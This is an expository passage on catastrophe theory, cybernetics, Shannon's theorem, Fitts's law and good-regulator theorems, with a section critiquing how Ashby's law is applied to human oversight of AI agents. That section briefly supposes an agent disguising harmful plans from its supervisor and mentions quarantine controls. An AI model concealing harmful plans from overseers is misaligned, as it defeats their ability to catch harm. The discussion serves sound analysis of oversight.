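Thom and Zeeman had never wanted quite the same thing from catastrophe theory. The mathematician Michael Deakin arranged Thom's visit to Australia in 1976 and discussed these questions with him. In *History of Mathematics* (Deakin, 2006), he explains that Thom wanted biologists and social scientists to classify more and measure less. Thom's model was structural linguistics, which groups languages by how they work. For instance, Hungarian and Basque both build words by joining smaller units, although they have no known common ancestor. Such a theory is meant to describe things efficiently and doesn't have to predict them.

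This preference sometimes led Thom astray. He objected to molecular biologists' claim that the genetic code explains how an embryo takes shape, comparing it to the idea that deciphering an alphabet is enough to understand a language. Deakin thinks that Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, won this argument, because genes can switch on and off as an embryo develops, much as a computer program can contain instructions that run only under certain conditions. Ancient Hittite is also a counterexample to Thom's comparison, since deciphering its script let scholars recognise the language as Indo-European and then translate it.

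In 1983 Thom wrote that the main criticism of the models, that they were inadequate in practice, was "in essence well founded". He says in the interviews that he had admitted as much almost a year before the American attacks, and that he had told Zeeman it would take a miracle to get numerical results from the theory. Zeeman, an optimist, disagreed. When critics told Thom that he was offering only a metaphor, he took it as a compliment, because he thought a metaphor was progress where people had nothing before. *Catastrophe theory and its critics* (Boutot, 1993) similarly defends the theory as a way of understanding reality, not of acting on it, while accepting that its practical results are limited.

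A theory can fairly be valued for the understanding it gives, just as a good metaphor may lead someone to a true idea. But the idea still needs evidence, and this defence gives up Zeeman's hope that the models would supply predictions that could be checked.

Thom found another setback more discouraging. He had assumed that nearly all systems of differential equations are structurally stable, meaning that a tiny change in the equations leaves the overall pattern the same. Mathematicians proved that this fails in four dimensions, where tiny changes can turn some systems into infinitely many different types. Thom says this wrecked the theory's foundations. It did end his hope of extending the theory to systems in general, but the classification of potentials is a separate theorem and still holds.

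When the criticism began in 1977, Thom worried that his theory might "have the same fate as cybernetics", the study of control and communication in machines and animals, which had also promised a great deal. He later called what happened a subtle kind of shipwreck, in which the theory's ambitions failed but model-builders kept most of its ideas. The historian David Aubin opens *From Catastrophe to Chaos* with this remark.

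### The Navy's conditions for funding

Meanwhile, the US Office of Naval Research wanted to know whether catastrophe theory could help it understand organisations. Zeeman had given a paper in 1980 on catastrophe models of administration, including job satisfaction and committee behaviour. The Navy office paid for Johnson and Lacher's study, which brought together mathematicians, statisticians and university administrators, including Zeeman himself.

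It recommended that research on organisations should wait until somebody had shown that the theory was useful anywhere in social science. To find out, the Navy should support some applied projects for three to five years and see them through to the end. These had to involve experiments and data, and a proposal had to meet four conditions:

- name the variables in the model;
- argue, as far as possible in qualitative terms, that the model is plausible;
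- say which variables can and should be measured;
- say how to measure them.

Johnson and Lacher also listed some bad signs, such as an applicant confusing the model with reality, stating its hypotheses vaguely or misunderstanding Thom's theorem. The last was an "overambitious output/input ratio", by which they meant a proposal to solve major problems or understand complex phenomena with relatively little effort.

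These conditions separate models that might otherwise look alike. The dog model does rather well, because Lorenz had already suggested how to judge both of its controls, and it mainly needed someone to observe dogs. It is much less clear what we should measure to gauge the threat a nation feels.

The warning about ambition is especially useful to people who can't follow the mathematics, since they can often see how much work went into a claim. But an ambitious claim can still be right. Newton explained the tides and the motions of the planets with one law of gravitation, but he had many years of astronomical observations to draw on, and anyone could check his results against more of them.

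### Cusps fitted to data

Loren Cobb, a statistician who took part in the Navy study, had already developed a way to fit a cusp to data. He added random disturbances to the model, so that each setting of the controls gives a probability distribution over states, with a peak for each dip in the potential. A statistician can choose the constants that make the observed data most probable and compare the result with a simpler model that never has two peaks. If the simpler model fits the data as well, there is no reason to believe in the cusp. The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state, which often isn't true of people or economies.

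In 1986 Fischer and Jammernegg used Cobb's method on American inflation between 1957 and 1983. They placed the cusp point at about 7 percent unemployment and 7 percent expected inflation. By their account, the economy jumped to the high-inflation state in 1973–74, came back down, jumped again at the end of 1977, and after 1980 returned gradually to low inflation by going around the cusp point. This claim is much more definite than anything in the war model, but it rests on two upward jumps in a single country, and Rosser describes the underlying model as ad hoc. Another fitting method, from 1987, was criticized for having so many adjustable constants that it would find cusps where there were none.

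Ecologists had more success with the theory. In 1986 Carl Walters used a fold model of trout in the Great Lakes to study how to get large catches without making the population collapse. Rosser argues that this refutes the claim that catastrophe theory had no practical applications.

Researchers who study lakes, fisheries and the climate also look for early-warning signals of sudden changes of this kind, which they call tipping points. Such signals are possible because a dip becomes flatter before it disappears. Suppose that, after a small disturbance, the state slides back at a speed equal to the slope of the potential. Its recovery rate then depends on the curvature at the bottom of the dip, which is 3x^2 − b for the standard cusp. With b at 3, the lower dip has a curvature of 6 when a is 0, about 1.16 when a is 1.9, and about 0.35 when a is 1.99. Recovery therefore takes about seventeen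 times as long at 1.99, just before the jump at 2, as at 0. Random disturbances also have more time to build up, so the state fluctuates more widely.

An ecologist can look for slow recovery and growing fluctuations without knowing the potential, so these signs are more useful than Zeeman's five features, none of which warns of a jump. But they are not reliable. A large enough shock can push a system out of a deep dip without either sign appearing first, and fluctuations may grow only because the disturbances have become stronger.

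Researchers have also applied catastrophe theory again to the development of the embryo, the problem that first interested Thom. Conrad Waddington, the embryologist who organised the meetings where Thom worked out his ideas, pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling through branching valleys, each leading to a different type of cell. In 2021 David Rand, Meritxell Sáez and colleagues listed all the ways a cell can choose among three fates when at most two controls vary. They answered the old objection about potentials with results of Smale's, which imply that potentials can describe a broad class of gene networks.

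In 2022 Sáez, Rand and colleagues fitted a landscape of this kind to experiments on stem cells. The fitted model accurately predicted which cell types different combinations of chemical signals would produce, and it revealed two distinct ways for a cell to choose between two fates. The mathematics limits which landscapes are possible, and the experiments determine which one fits. Zeeman's social models had nothing comparable to these experiments.

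### The cost of rejecting everything at once

Popular accounts usually describe a complete collapse. Szpiro (2006), in *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*, says that the theory suddenly vanished from the scholarly literature. In the 1990s, the science writer John Horgan used catastrophe theory as his prime example of an intellectual fad. Rosser complains that Horgan expected to discredit chaos theory and complexity theory just by comparing them to it.

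Mathematicians never rejected the theory to the same extent. Thom's ideas of structural stability and genericity have now entered every mathematician's subconscious, according to *René Thom, catastrophe theorist, in the spotlight* (2023). In economics, by contrast, Rosser found that hardly any papers in leading journals had mentioned catastrophe theory in the decade before 2003. After the stock-market crash of 1987, many economists turned to chaos theory, which was then fashionable, and almost nobody tried Zeeman's model of such crashes.

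It is hard to say how much harm this did, because some of the mathematics carried on under other names. Wagener's 2003 paper modelling pollution in a lake never mentions catastrophe theory, but one of the model's central conditions involves a kind of cusp that Thom described in 1972. Perhaps little was lost except credit, but people who avoid the name may also miss the critics' work, including the objections about potentials and time, which anyone building such a model ought to know.

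A poor record is a good reason to be suspicious of the next model from the same field, especially for a reader with little time. But it can't replace looking at the model, because most of the sound objections were about particular cases. Only some systems have a potential, and Zeeman could measure tension badly in a prison and still have a good idea about traders. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, also relies on the geometry of singularities, but we can't judge whether it is right from Berry's success with caustics or Zeeman's failure at Gartree.

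## Cybernetics and information theory outside their original fields

Cybernetics was even more ambitious than catastrophe theory. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched the movement with his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, about control and communication in animals and machines. One of its central ideas is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and adjusts what it does next. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, and a central bank raises interest rates when prices climb too fast. Wiener argued that flows of information gave a unified theory of animals, machines and societies, as Geoghegan recounts in *The Historiographic Conceptualization of Information*.

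Engineers, brain researchers and anthropologists discussed such ideas at the ten Macy conferences, which began in 1946. The first was titled "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems", according to Moritz Ingwersen's BSLS review of Ronald R. Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment*.

In the movement's best-known textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby (1956) praised the subject for offering a single vocabulary for very different systems. Engineers described servo-mechanisms (machines that correct their own errors) in the language of automatic pilots, radio sets and hydraulic brakes, while doctors described the cerebellum in the language of the dissecting room, which made it needlessly hard to relate the two. Ashby expected to find many parallels between machines, brains and societies. But he also cautioned, as enthusiasts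 often forgot, that related fields can suggest ideas to each other but cannot prove each other's laws.

### A theorem about noisy channels

Also in 1948, Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories published the theory of communication that became information theory. His measure of information, entropy, is based on how uncertain we are about which message the sender will choose, regardless of what the messages mean. If there are eight equally likely messages, three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the chosen one, so the choice carries 3 bits of information.

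Suppose a channel transmits 0s and 1s, but noise flips each bit independently with probability 0.11. The sender could transmit every bit three times and let the receiver take the majority. This is Condorcet's jury again, with three voters who are each right 89 percent of the time, and it cuts the error rate from 11 percent to 3.4 percent. Sending five copies cuts it to 1.1 percent, but the message takes five times as long to send. With this method, bringing the error rate closer to zero always requires more copies and therefore more time.

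Shannon proved that it doesn't. The capacity of this channel is

C = 1 + 0.11 log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.50 bits per use.

For any transmission rate below a channel's capacity, some code makes the chance of error as small as we like. No code can do this at rates above capacity. If the capacity is half a bit per use, for example, a sender can get a million bits through almost perfectly with slightly more than two million uses of the channel.

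A rough count shows where the half comes from. In a block of 1,000 bits, the noise flips about 110, and there are roughly 2^500 ways to choose which ones. Each message therefore needs about 2^500 strings set aside for its damaged versions. There are 2^1000 strings in all, so the receiver can tell apart about 2^500 messages. That means 1,000 uses of the channel carry about 500 bits, or half a bit per use.

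John Pierce, an engineer who worked alongside Shannon, points out in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973) that entropy and capacity are important because a theorem relates them. The theorem showed engineers which schemes were impossible, much as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion, and that nearly error-free transmission over noisy channels was possible. It easily passes the removal test, since common sense suggests that greater accuracy requires ever more repetition.

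Shannon's theorem has equally definite conditions: the channel's error rate must be known, the sender must be free to choose the code, and both ends must tolerate long delays. The proof shows only that good codes exist, and it took others decades to find practical ones.

### The bandwagon

Many of Shannon's readers wanted more than this. The mathematician Warren Weaver, who wrote an introduction to the theory, distinguished the technical problem of transmitting symbols from the problems of conveying meaning and of affecting what the recipient does. He recognised that Shannon had solved only the technical problem, but argued that the theory mattered for the other two as well, and would even help with translation between languages. Other people applied the theory to art.

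In such cases, the channel is often hard to define. If a painting communicates something to a visitor in a gallery, we don't know the set of messages the painter was choosing from, how likely each one was, or what would count as receiving the wrong one. Without these, the painting has no entropy in Shannon's sense and the gallery has no capacity, so the theorem doesn't apply.

A more careful attempt in biology also failed. In 1951 Homer Jacobson estimated the information capacity of the human ear at about 50,000 bits per second, and that of the eye at 4.3 million. Pierce objected that nobody knew enough about the source of the messages or their destination, and that in a living creature the encoding is already fixed. Shannon's theorem describes what a well-chosen code could achieve, but nobody can choose a new code for the optic nerve. Pierce also thought the figures were unreasonably high.

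Shannon had someone guess a printed English text letter by letter, and estimated from the guesses that each character carries about 1 bit. Someone reading 25 characters a second therefore takes in about 25 bits a second from the text, a tiny fraction of Jacobson's 4.3 million. Jacobson's figure could still be a correct upper limit on something in the eye, but it is a poor guide to how much a person can learn by looking.

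*The Bandwagon* (Shannon, 1956), a one-page note, warned that information theory had "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments." Shannon named biology, psychology, linguistics, economics and the theory of organisation among the fields applying it. He thought many of its concepts would prove useful in other fields, but that borrowing its terms wasn't enough. He said researchers should first understand the mathematics and its use in communication, then form hypotheses and test them. For example, he wrote that if a person sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder, that is "an experimental and not a mathematical fact". He also asked his colleagues for more research, less exposition, and fewer but better papers.

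### Fitts's law

Two years earlier, the psychologist Paul Fitts had done almost exactly what Shannon recommended. Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, announced that he would use only the theory's basic concepts, such as noise and channel capacity. One of Shannon's formulas gives the capacity of a channel in terms of the ratio of signal to noise. Fitts treated the distance a hand has to move as the signal and the width of its target as the noise. This led him to a formula for the time T that an aimed movement takes:

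T = a + b log₂(2A/W).

Here A is the distance to the centre of the target, W is the target's width, and a and b are constants found by experiment. The logarithm is the "index of difficulty", measured in bits. A movement of 8 inches to a target 1 inch wide has a difficulty of log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds 1 bit.

Fitts had people tap back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus, as fast as they could, for sixteen combinations of distance and width. With the lighter of his two styluses, the best-fitting line for the average time in seconds is T = 0.013 + 0.095 × difficulty, which accounts for about 97 percent of the variation. Four combinations had a difficulty of 4 bits. They ranged from 2 inches with a quarter-inch plate to 16 inches with a 2-inch plate, yet all four average times were between 0.35 and 0.40 seconds. Later researchers found similarly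 good fits in very different settings, including under water and under a microscope, and designers now use Fitts's law to predict how quickly people can point at things on a screen.

The law's success doesn't show that Shannon's theorem applies to arm movements. Fitts never proved that the muscles meet the theorem's conditions, and the same formula follows from a simpler idea that involves no channel or code. Suppose the hand makes a series of corrections, each taking the same time and halving the remaining distance. If it starts at a distance A from the target's centre, it needs log₂(2A/W) corrections to get within W/2 of the centre. Information theory led Fitts to a good guess, which people had reason to believe because of his measurements.

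### The transfer test

So a formalism can be useful in a new field in two ways. When someone borrows an idea and tests it, as Fitts did, the evidence comes from the new field and the original theorem adds little to it. Someone can also claim that a theorem already proves something about the new field. This can save a lot of work, because an engineer with a new kind of cable doesn't have to prove Shannon's theorem again, but does have to check that the cable behaves like one of the channels the theorem covers.

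The transfer test for claims of this kind has three parts: naming the theorem, saying what each of its terms stands for in the new field, and showing that its conditions hold there. If nobody can name a theorem, the borrowed words may still be a useful metaphor, but they prove nothing. If a condition fails, the conclusion could still be true, or a weaker version of the theorem might apply. Jacobson's estimates fail the test because nobody can choose the eye's code. Ashby's most famous theorem is an example of how easily people can overlook a condition.

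### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety is usually summarized in his own phrase, "variety can destroy variety", where "variety" means the number of different possibilities, or the logarithm of that number. The law concerns a regulator, such as a thermostat or an automatic pilot, that is meant to keep something steady despite disturbances. Ashby presents it as a game. A disturbance picks a row of a table, the regulator picks a column based on that row, and the entry where they meet is the outcome.

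Suppose the weather would make a room 0 to 7 degrees warmer than its owner wants, with all eight whole numbers equally likely. The cooler has only two settings, off and on, and turning it on lowers the temperature by 4 degrees.

| Warming from the weather | Result with cooler off | Result with cooler on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
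| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |

If the cooler comes on only when the warming is 4 degrees or more, the room ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm. No rule can produce fewer than four outcomes. Each temperature appears at most once in each column, so at most two disturbances can lead to it, and the eight disturbances must lead to at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3 and the regulator has 1, so the outcomes must have at least 3 − 1 = 2.

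The argument assumes that, under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, a condition people usually omit when they quote the law. Suppose the owner cares only about being comfortable, and is comfortable whenever the room is 0 to 3 degrees too warm. The table then has only two outcomes, comfortable and uncomfortable, and each appears four times in each column. With the same two settings, the cooler now produces a single outcome, comfortable, for all eight disturbances.

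Ashby knew this and gave a more general version. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes is the number of disturbances divided by the product of k and the number of responses. Here that is 8/(4 × 2) = 1. His example of a tortoise's shell is more extreme, because the shell makes many kinds of blow harmless without the tortoise choosing a response.

The law also gives only the minimum variety needed for control. A cooler with eight settings that lowered the temperature by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7 degrees would have as much variety as the weather, but it would still leave eight different outcomes.

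In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web), Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn warn that the popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, is not true in general. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids many different poisons.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety a "limited tautology", while the online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Calling it a tautology is a weak objection, because every theorem follows from its premises, and Condorcet's theorem still gave us figures we didn't have. Dewhurst's better objection is that someone who takes the law for a general fact about the world may overlook good ways to control a system, such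 as giving it a shell.

### Human oversight of AI agents

This mistake matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, use Ashby's law to argue that people can't oversee large numbers of agents without help. They reason that the variety of the agents' behaviour multiplies as companies add agents and tools, while the variety of human thought stays fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

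They state the law without Ashby's condition, which many kinds of oversight don't meet. Suppose a supervisor can approve or block any of a thousand plans that an agent might propose, ten of which are harmful. Approving a plan leads to useful work or to harm, and blocking it leads to no work. Only these three outcomes matter, so each column of Ashby's table repeats an outcome hundreds of times. With just two responses, the supervisor can prevent all the harm without losing any useful work, provided that she recognises the ten harmful plans.

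She may well fail to recognise the bad plans, either because there are too many plans to read or because the agent disguises the bad ones. These worries are serious, but they concern her time and knowledge. Ashby's count of responses doesn't address them, because his regulator sees every disturbance before it responds. Telukunta and colleagues could reach much the same conclusion just by comparing how fast agents act with how fast people read.

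The condition is more plausible when every mistake needs its own repair. Suppose agents can damage a database in eight ways, and any one repair leaves a different result for each. A supervisor who knows only two repairs can't reduce the number of possible results below four. But if she can restore the whole database from a backup, that one response undoes all eight kinds of damage.

Telukunta and colleagues also write the law as an inequality:

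H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O).

H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the entropy of the oversight, and H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the behaviour that remains once we know the oversight. The right-hand side measures how much the oversight reveals about the behaviour, and by a basic result of information theory it can never be more than H(O). If an agent chooses among eight equally likely behaviours while its supervisor ignores it and tosses a coin, the toss reveals nothing about the behaviour, so the right-hand side is 3 − 3 = 0 bits and the left-hand side is 1 bit. Even this supervisor satisfies the inequality, so the inequality can't show that unaided human oversight fails.

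Another inequality in the framework requires human variety, multiplied by the gain from tools such as automated triage, to be at least as great as the agents' variety. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to treat any shortfall as a reason not to deploy. Without Ashby's condition, this rule could block agents that a good backup would make safe enough. It could also approve agents whose supervisors have many responses but not the right ones. Many of the paper's recommended controls are still sensible, including one that shuts down and quarantines any agent that breaks certain rules. That control is useful because a single response deals with many kinds of misbehaviour.

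*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses "requisite variety" more loosely, to mean the capacity to deal with whatever the environment does. Its example is a heater that must be powerful enough for a blizzard. But power isn't variety in Ashby's sense. A strong heater that only switches on and off may do very well in a blizzard where a weak one with a hundred settings will fail. The looser idea doesn't need Ashby's theorem, but it is still a reasonable item on a checklist of what people need to stay in control, and the paper doesn't present it as a proof that they will lose control.

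### How cybernetics lost its standing

Wiener doubted some transfers, according to the historian Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), as summarised in Thomas Swann's *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*. He was happy for social scientists to use the general principles of cybernetics, but he didn't think they could use his mathematical theory of prediction, because they lacked long enough runs of consistent data. In effect he applied the transfer test to his own work. But the movement had already spread well beyond his control, and he had to get his lawyer to stop L. Ron Hubbard's Dianetics Foundation from using his name.

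By the 1960s, even people close to cybernetics thought it was losing its standing as a quantitative science. Grey Walter, who had worked in the field, complained that its theorems had rarely predicted anything new or explained anything mysterious. Thom later feared the same fate for catastrophe theory. Cybernetics lost standing partly because of its weak results, but also because many scientists had come to regard it as a fad and the public associated it with science fiction about robots and automated control. After the Soviet Union took up cybernetics, American government money, much of it from the CIA, revived the field for a while.

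The founders also never agreed on what their universal science contained. The Macy group turned from feedback to the measurement of information after about 1949, according to a review of Kline's book in *Reviews of Recent Publications* (2019). Later researchers divided cybernetics into specialities such as medical and management cybernetics, or took what they had learned back to their original fields.

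Control engineering and coding theory did much better with narrower aims. An engineer designing an autopilot can write equations for a particular aircraft, measure how it responds to its rudder, and calculate whether feedback will reduce a disturbance or make it worse. Control theorists also found exact conditions for when a machine's sensor readings are enough to determine its state and when its controls can steer it to a chosen state.

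Progress in coding was slower than the theorem might suggest. In 1973 Pierce still thought error-correcting codes were most useful in rare special cases, such as sending data from the Mariner spacecraft. Cheap electronics changed that. A scratched compact disc is a noisy channel whose code the manufacturer can choose, and Noll (2016), in *Claude E. Shannon*, credits error-correcting codes with making CDs and DVDs practical.

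Cybernetics had lost its status as a universal science by the 1970s, according to Benjamin Peters's review *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*. Some researchers had wanted to avoid the name long before then. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, said they invented the term "artificial intelligence" to distinguish their work from cybernetics.

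## Titles and names that claim more than the proof

Fourteen years after his textbook, Ashby published another theorem, this time with the engineer Roger Conant, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Many people know the theorem only by this title.

Conant and Ashby had practical reasons for wanting to prove that good control requires a model. Researchers were building models of air traffic around New York and of the hormones of pregnant sheep, and a sponsor could always object that the modelling was a waste of time. A proof would answer that objection and also settle an old question about whether the brain works by modelling its surroundings. Their proof is sound, but its result is much weaker than the one stated in the title.

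### What the theorem establishes

The setup resembles Ashby's game with the table. S is the event in the system, R is the regulator's action and Z is the outcome. Events occur at random, with fixed probabilities. The regulator still sees each event before it acts, but it may now choose at random among several actions.

Conant and Ashby start from the natural idea that a regulator's job is to bring about good outcomes. A hunter, for example, regulates well if the shot hits the pheasant. But they then switch criteria and define regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy is Shannon's measure of uncertainty, so it is zero when the outcome is always the same. They liked this measure because it works even when outcomes can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

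A staircase lamp has switches at the top and bottom of the stairs, and it is on only when the switches are in different positions. In symbols, Z = S xor R, where Z is the lamp, S is the top switch and R is the bottom switch. Someone upstairs sets the top switch up or down at random, with equal probability. The regulator looks at the top switch and then sets the bottom one.

Suppose the regulator puts its switch down whenever the top switch is down, but tosses a coin whenever the top switch is up. The lamp is then off 75 percent of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.81 bits. If, instead of tossing the coin, the regulator picks the position that gives the more common outcome, the lamp is always off and the entropy falls to zero.

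The paper's main lemma generalises this. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same event with actions that lead to different outcomes, it can always lower the entropy by shifting probability towards the likelier outcome, or towards either one if they are equally likely. So under an optimal regulator, a given event always leads to the same outcome. The regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex. Without that randomness, the regulator has one fixed action for each event, so R = h(S) for some function h.

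The theorem proves nothing more than that. It does have some content, since randomness can be useful in other settings. A rock-paper-scissors player should randomise because an opponent can exploit a pattern, whereas the events here have fixed probabilities whatever the regulator does. But this is a fact about randomness, and the word "model" comes in only because Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model of the system when its actions are a function of the system's events.

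They knew that this choice needed defending. They had looked for a natural definition of "model" by considering a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, and a subway map that gets only the connections right. They found no boundary between models and everything else, and the mathematical notion of isomorphism had just as many versions. They admitted that with so many definitions available, an author could seemingly prove "practically any assertion one likes", including their own title, by picking the right ones. They went ahead because they thought their definition described a case worth stating.

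### Three words in the title

The definition of "model" gives a sensible result in the staircase example. A regulator that sets the bottom switch to match the top one keeps the lamp off. Anyone who sees the bottom switch can then tell how the top one is set, so the regulator carries one bit of information about the system.

If an electrician disconnects the top switch, the lamp depends on the bottom one alone, and the best way to keep the lamp steady is to leave the bottom switch where it is. This regulator also has one fixed action for each event, "down" whether the top switch is up or down, so it counts as a model of the top switch. But it carries no information about the top switch. No optimal regulator of this lamp does, because moving the bottom switch would change the lamp. According to the paper's abstract, the regulator will be isomorphic with the system, which would normally mean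 a one-to-one correspondence, but the proof allows h to send every event to the same action.

The word "good" is a separate problem. With both switches connected again, a regulator could always do the opposite of the person upstairs. The lamp would then stay on day and night, the entropy would be zero, and this regulator would be exactly as "good" as the one that keeps the lamp off. A thermostat that holds a bedroom at a steady 60 degrees Celsius is good in the same sense. Conant and Ashby noticed that two optimal regulators might produce different outcomes, but set the possibility aside because it would only complicate the proof. They were right about the proof, but the difference matters a great deal to people trying to sleep in the house.

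We can easily fix this second problem by giving each outcome a score and calling a regulator good if its average score is as high as possible. If darkness scores higher than light, only copying is optimal on the staircase. The theorem also becomes easier to prove, since the regulator can choose the action with the best score for each event. But this doesn't fix the problem with the disconnected switch, where the best regulator still ignores the system and yet counts as a model of it.

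Even the word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is too strong, because they concede in their comments that optimal regulators with needless randomness are not models.

### How the title outlived the proof

Conant and Ashby still ended the paper by claiming that the theorem made model-building compulsory where it had been optional, and that the brain must therefore model its environment. The claim about the brain fails the transfer test because in the proof the regulator can respond differently to every event in the system, while a brain has to rely on its senses and often can't tell two events apart.

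The mathematician John Baez tried to work through the paper in 2016 and got stuck, because it uses basic notation in unusual ways and doesn't state its hypotheses clearly. He ended up writing down his own guess at what the theorem was meant to be. Most people who cite it have presumably not tried. According to *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, cognitive scientists cite it, along with a later result from control theory, as mathematical support for the idea that the best ways of acting require internal models. Engineers seem less impressed. The author of *Some remarks on regulator theorems no one asked for* asked around at the University of Illinois, where both men had worked, and a teacher there called the control-theory result trivial and said that was probably why nobody knew it. (This was admittedly a very small survey.)

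In late 2026, people still take the title as a statement of what the theorem proves. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues, correctly, that the theorem can't show that machines are conscious. But it accepts that the theorem establishes the need for internal models, and gives the thermostat as an example of a regulator that contains one. The example is a poor fit because an ordinary thermostat reacts to the temperature of the room, the outcome it is supposed to control, while Conant and Ashby said they would mostly consider regulators that react to the cause of a disturbance before the outcome changes. They illustrated the difference with a cow. When icy air blows on it, nerves in its skin detect the cold and it starts to produce heat before its blood has cooled. A slower mechanism in its brain, which responds only after the blood has cooled, serves only as a reserve.

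### Theorems that come closer to the title

Several researchers have tried to prove a result that justifies the title. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published a repaired version in 2021. He replaced entropy with an average score, as above, and changed the regulator's situation. The regulator now receives information at two separate times, and between them it keeps only what it has stored in memory. This stored information is the "model". The later information determines which task the regulator has to perform.

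Suppose someone reads a barometer in the morning and writes a note to consult later. The barometer has four possible readings. One means a 20 percent chance of rain, another means 50 percent, and the other two both mean 80 percent. If the only later decision is whether to take an umbrella, which is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 40 percent, the note needs only two versions, "umbrella" and "no umbrella". If the person might instead have to decide whether to cancel a picnic, which is sensible only above 60 percent, the note must also distinguish 50 percent from 80 percent. The two readings that mean 80 percent can share a version, so the shortest sufficient note has three versions, one for each possible chance of rain.

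Wentworth proved that this holds in general under three conditions. The regulator must perform as well as possible, and its memory must hold no more information than it needs. The possible tasks must also be varied enough that, whenever two pieces of early evidence imply different probabilities about the system, at least one task calls for different responses to them. The memory then corresponds exactly to the probabilities that the evidence supports. The theorem doesn't apply to the disconnected switch, because a regulator with only that one task doesn't meet the third condition.

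It is an improvement, although "model" still means less here than it could. The three notes could be red, green and blue cards, which would distinguish the right cases without having to resemble the weather or show how rain develops.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves a result about AI agents that can pursue many different goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other. A "world model" is an estimate of those probabilities. A goal may consist of up to n steps to complete in order, or of a choice between two such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

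Richens and colleagues show how to calculate a world model from just the choices that a competent agent makes. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with some probability p. We offer the robot a choice between two goals: the door opens at most 30 times in the next 100 pushes, or it opens more than 30 times. The robot has to show by an early move which goal it has chosen. A competent robot will usually choose the more likely one. We then repeat the choice with other numbers in place of 30, and we can estimate p from the number at which the robot switches goals.

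By their theorem, the estimate of a probability P is off by no more than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an optimal agent (δ = 0) and an event with P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. For an agent with only half the best possible success rate, the error is still at most 0.14 when n is 51. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 51, an optimal agent's estimate could be off by about 0.006, six times the true probability. This matters because Richens and colleagues suggest using extracted world models to make agents safer, and some of the dangers we most want an agent to know about are rare.

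They also prove that the many-step goals are necessary. An agent that only has to achieve something on its next move can be optimal without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. If pushing is the best way to open the door at once, the agent should push whether the door opens 1 percent of the time or 99 percent.

The experiments applied a simplified version of the method to agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The average error of the extracted model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments that the agent can see only in part.

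This is far more than Conant and Ashby proved, but the word "contain" can also mislead. The theorem shows that an agent's choices, taken together, determine the probabilities. It doesn't show that the agent has an internal part that represents them, or that it uses such a part to plan. Richens and colleagues point out the second limit. A lookup table that listed the right move for every goal would contain a world model in their sense.

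Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use "world model" in a different sense. On their definition, a neural network has a world model if some simple calculation turns its internal activity into a simplified description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. The model counts as learned only if an equally simple calculation couldn't produce that description from the network's input, since otherwise the description was already available in the data. They don't count a lookup table for tic-tac-toe as having a model of the game, however well it predicts the board. Unlike Richens and colleagues, they don't require any knowledge of what actions would do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of the term for video generators and learned simulators as well.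 Because the term has several meanings, two researchers can easily agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) took nearly the opposite approach to Wentworth and Richens. They dropped assumptions instead of adding them, because they wanted a theorem that covers every good regulator. The regulator doesn't have to see the whole system or be as simple as possible. It is good if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within a set of good states forever. "Model" here means a set of beliefs that an observer can attribute to the regulator.

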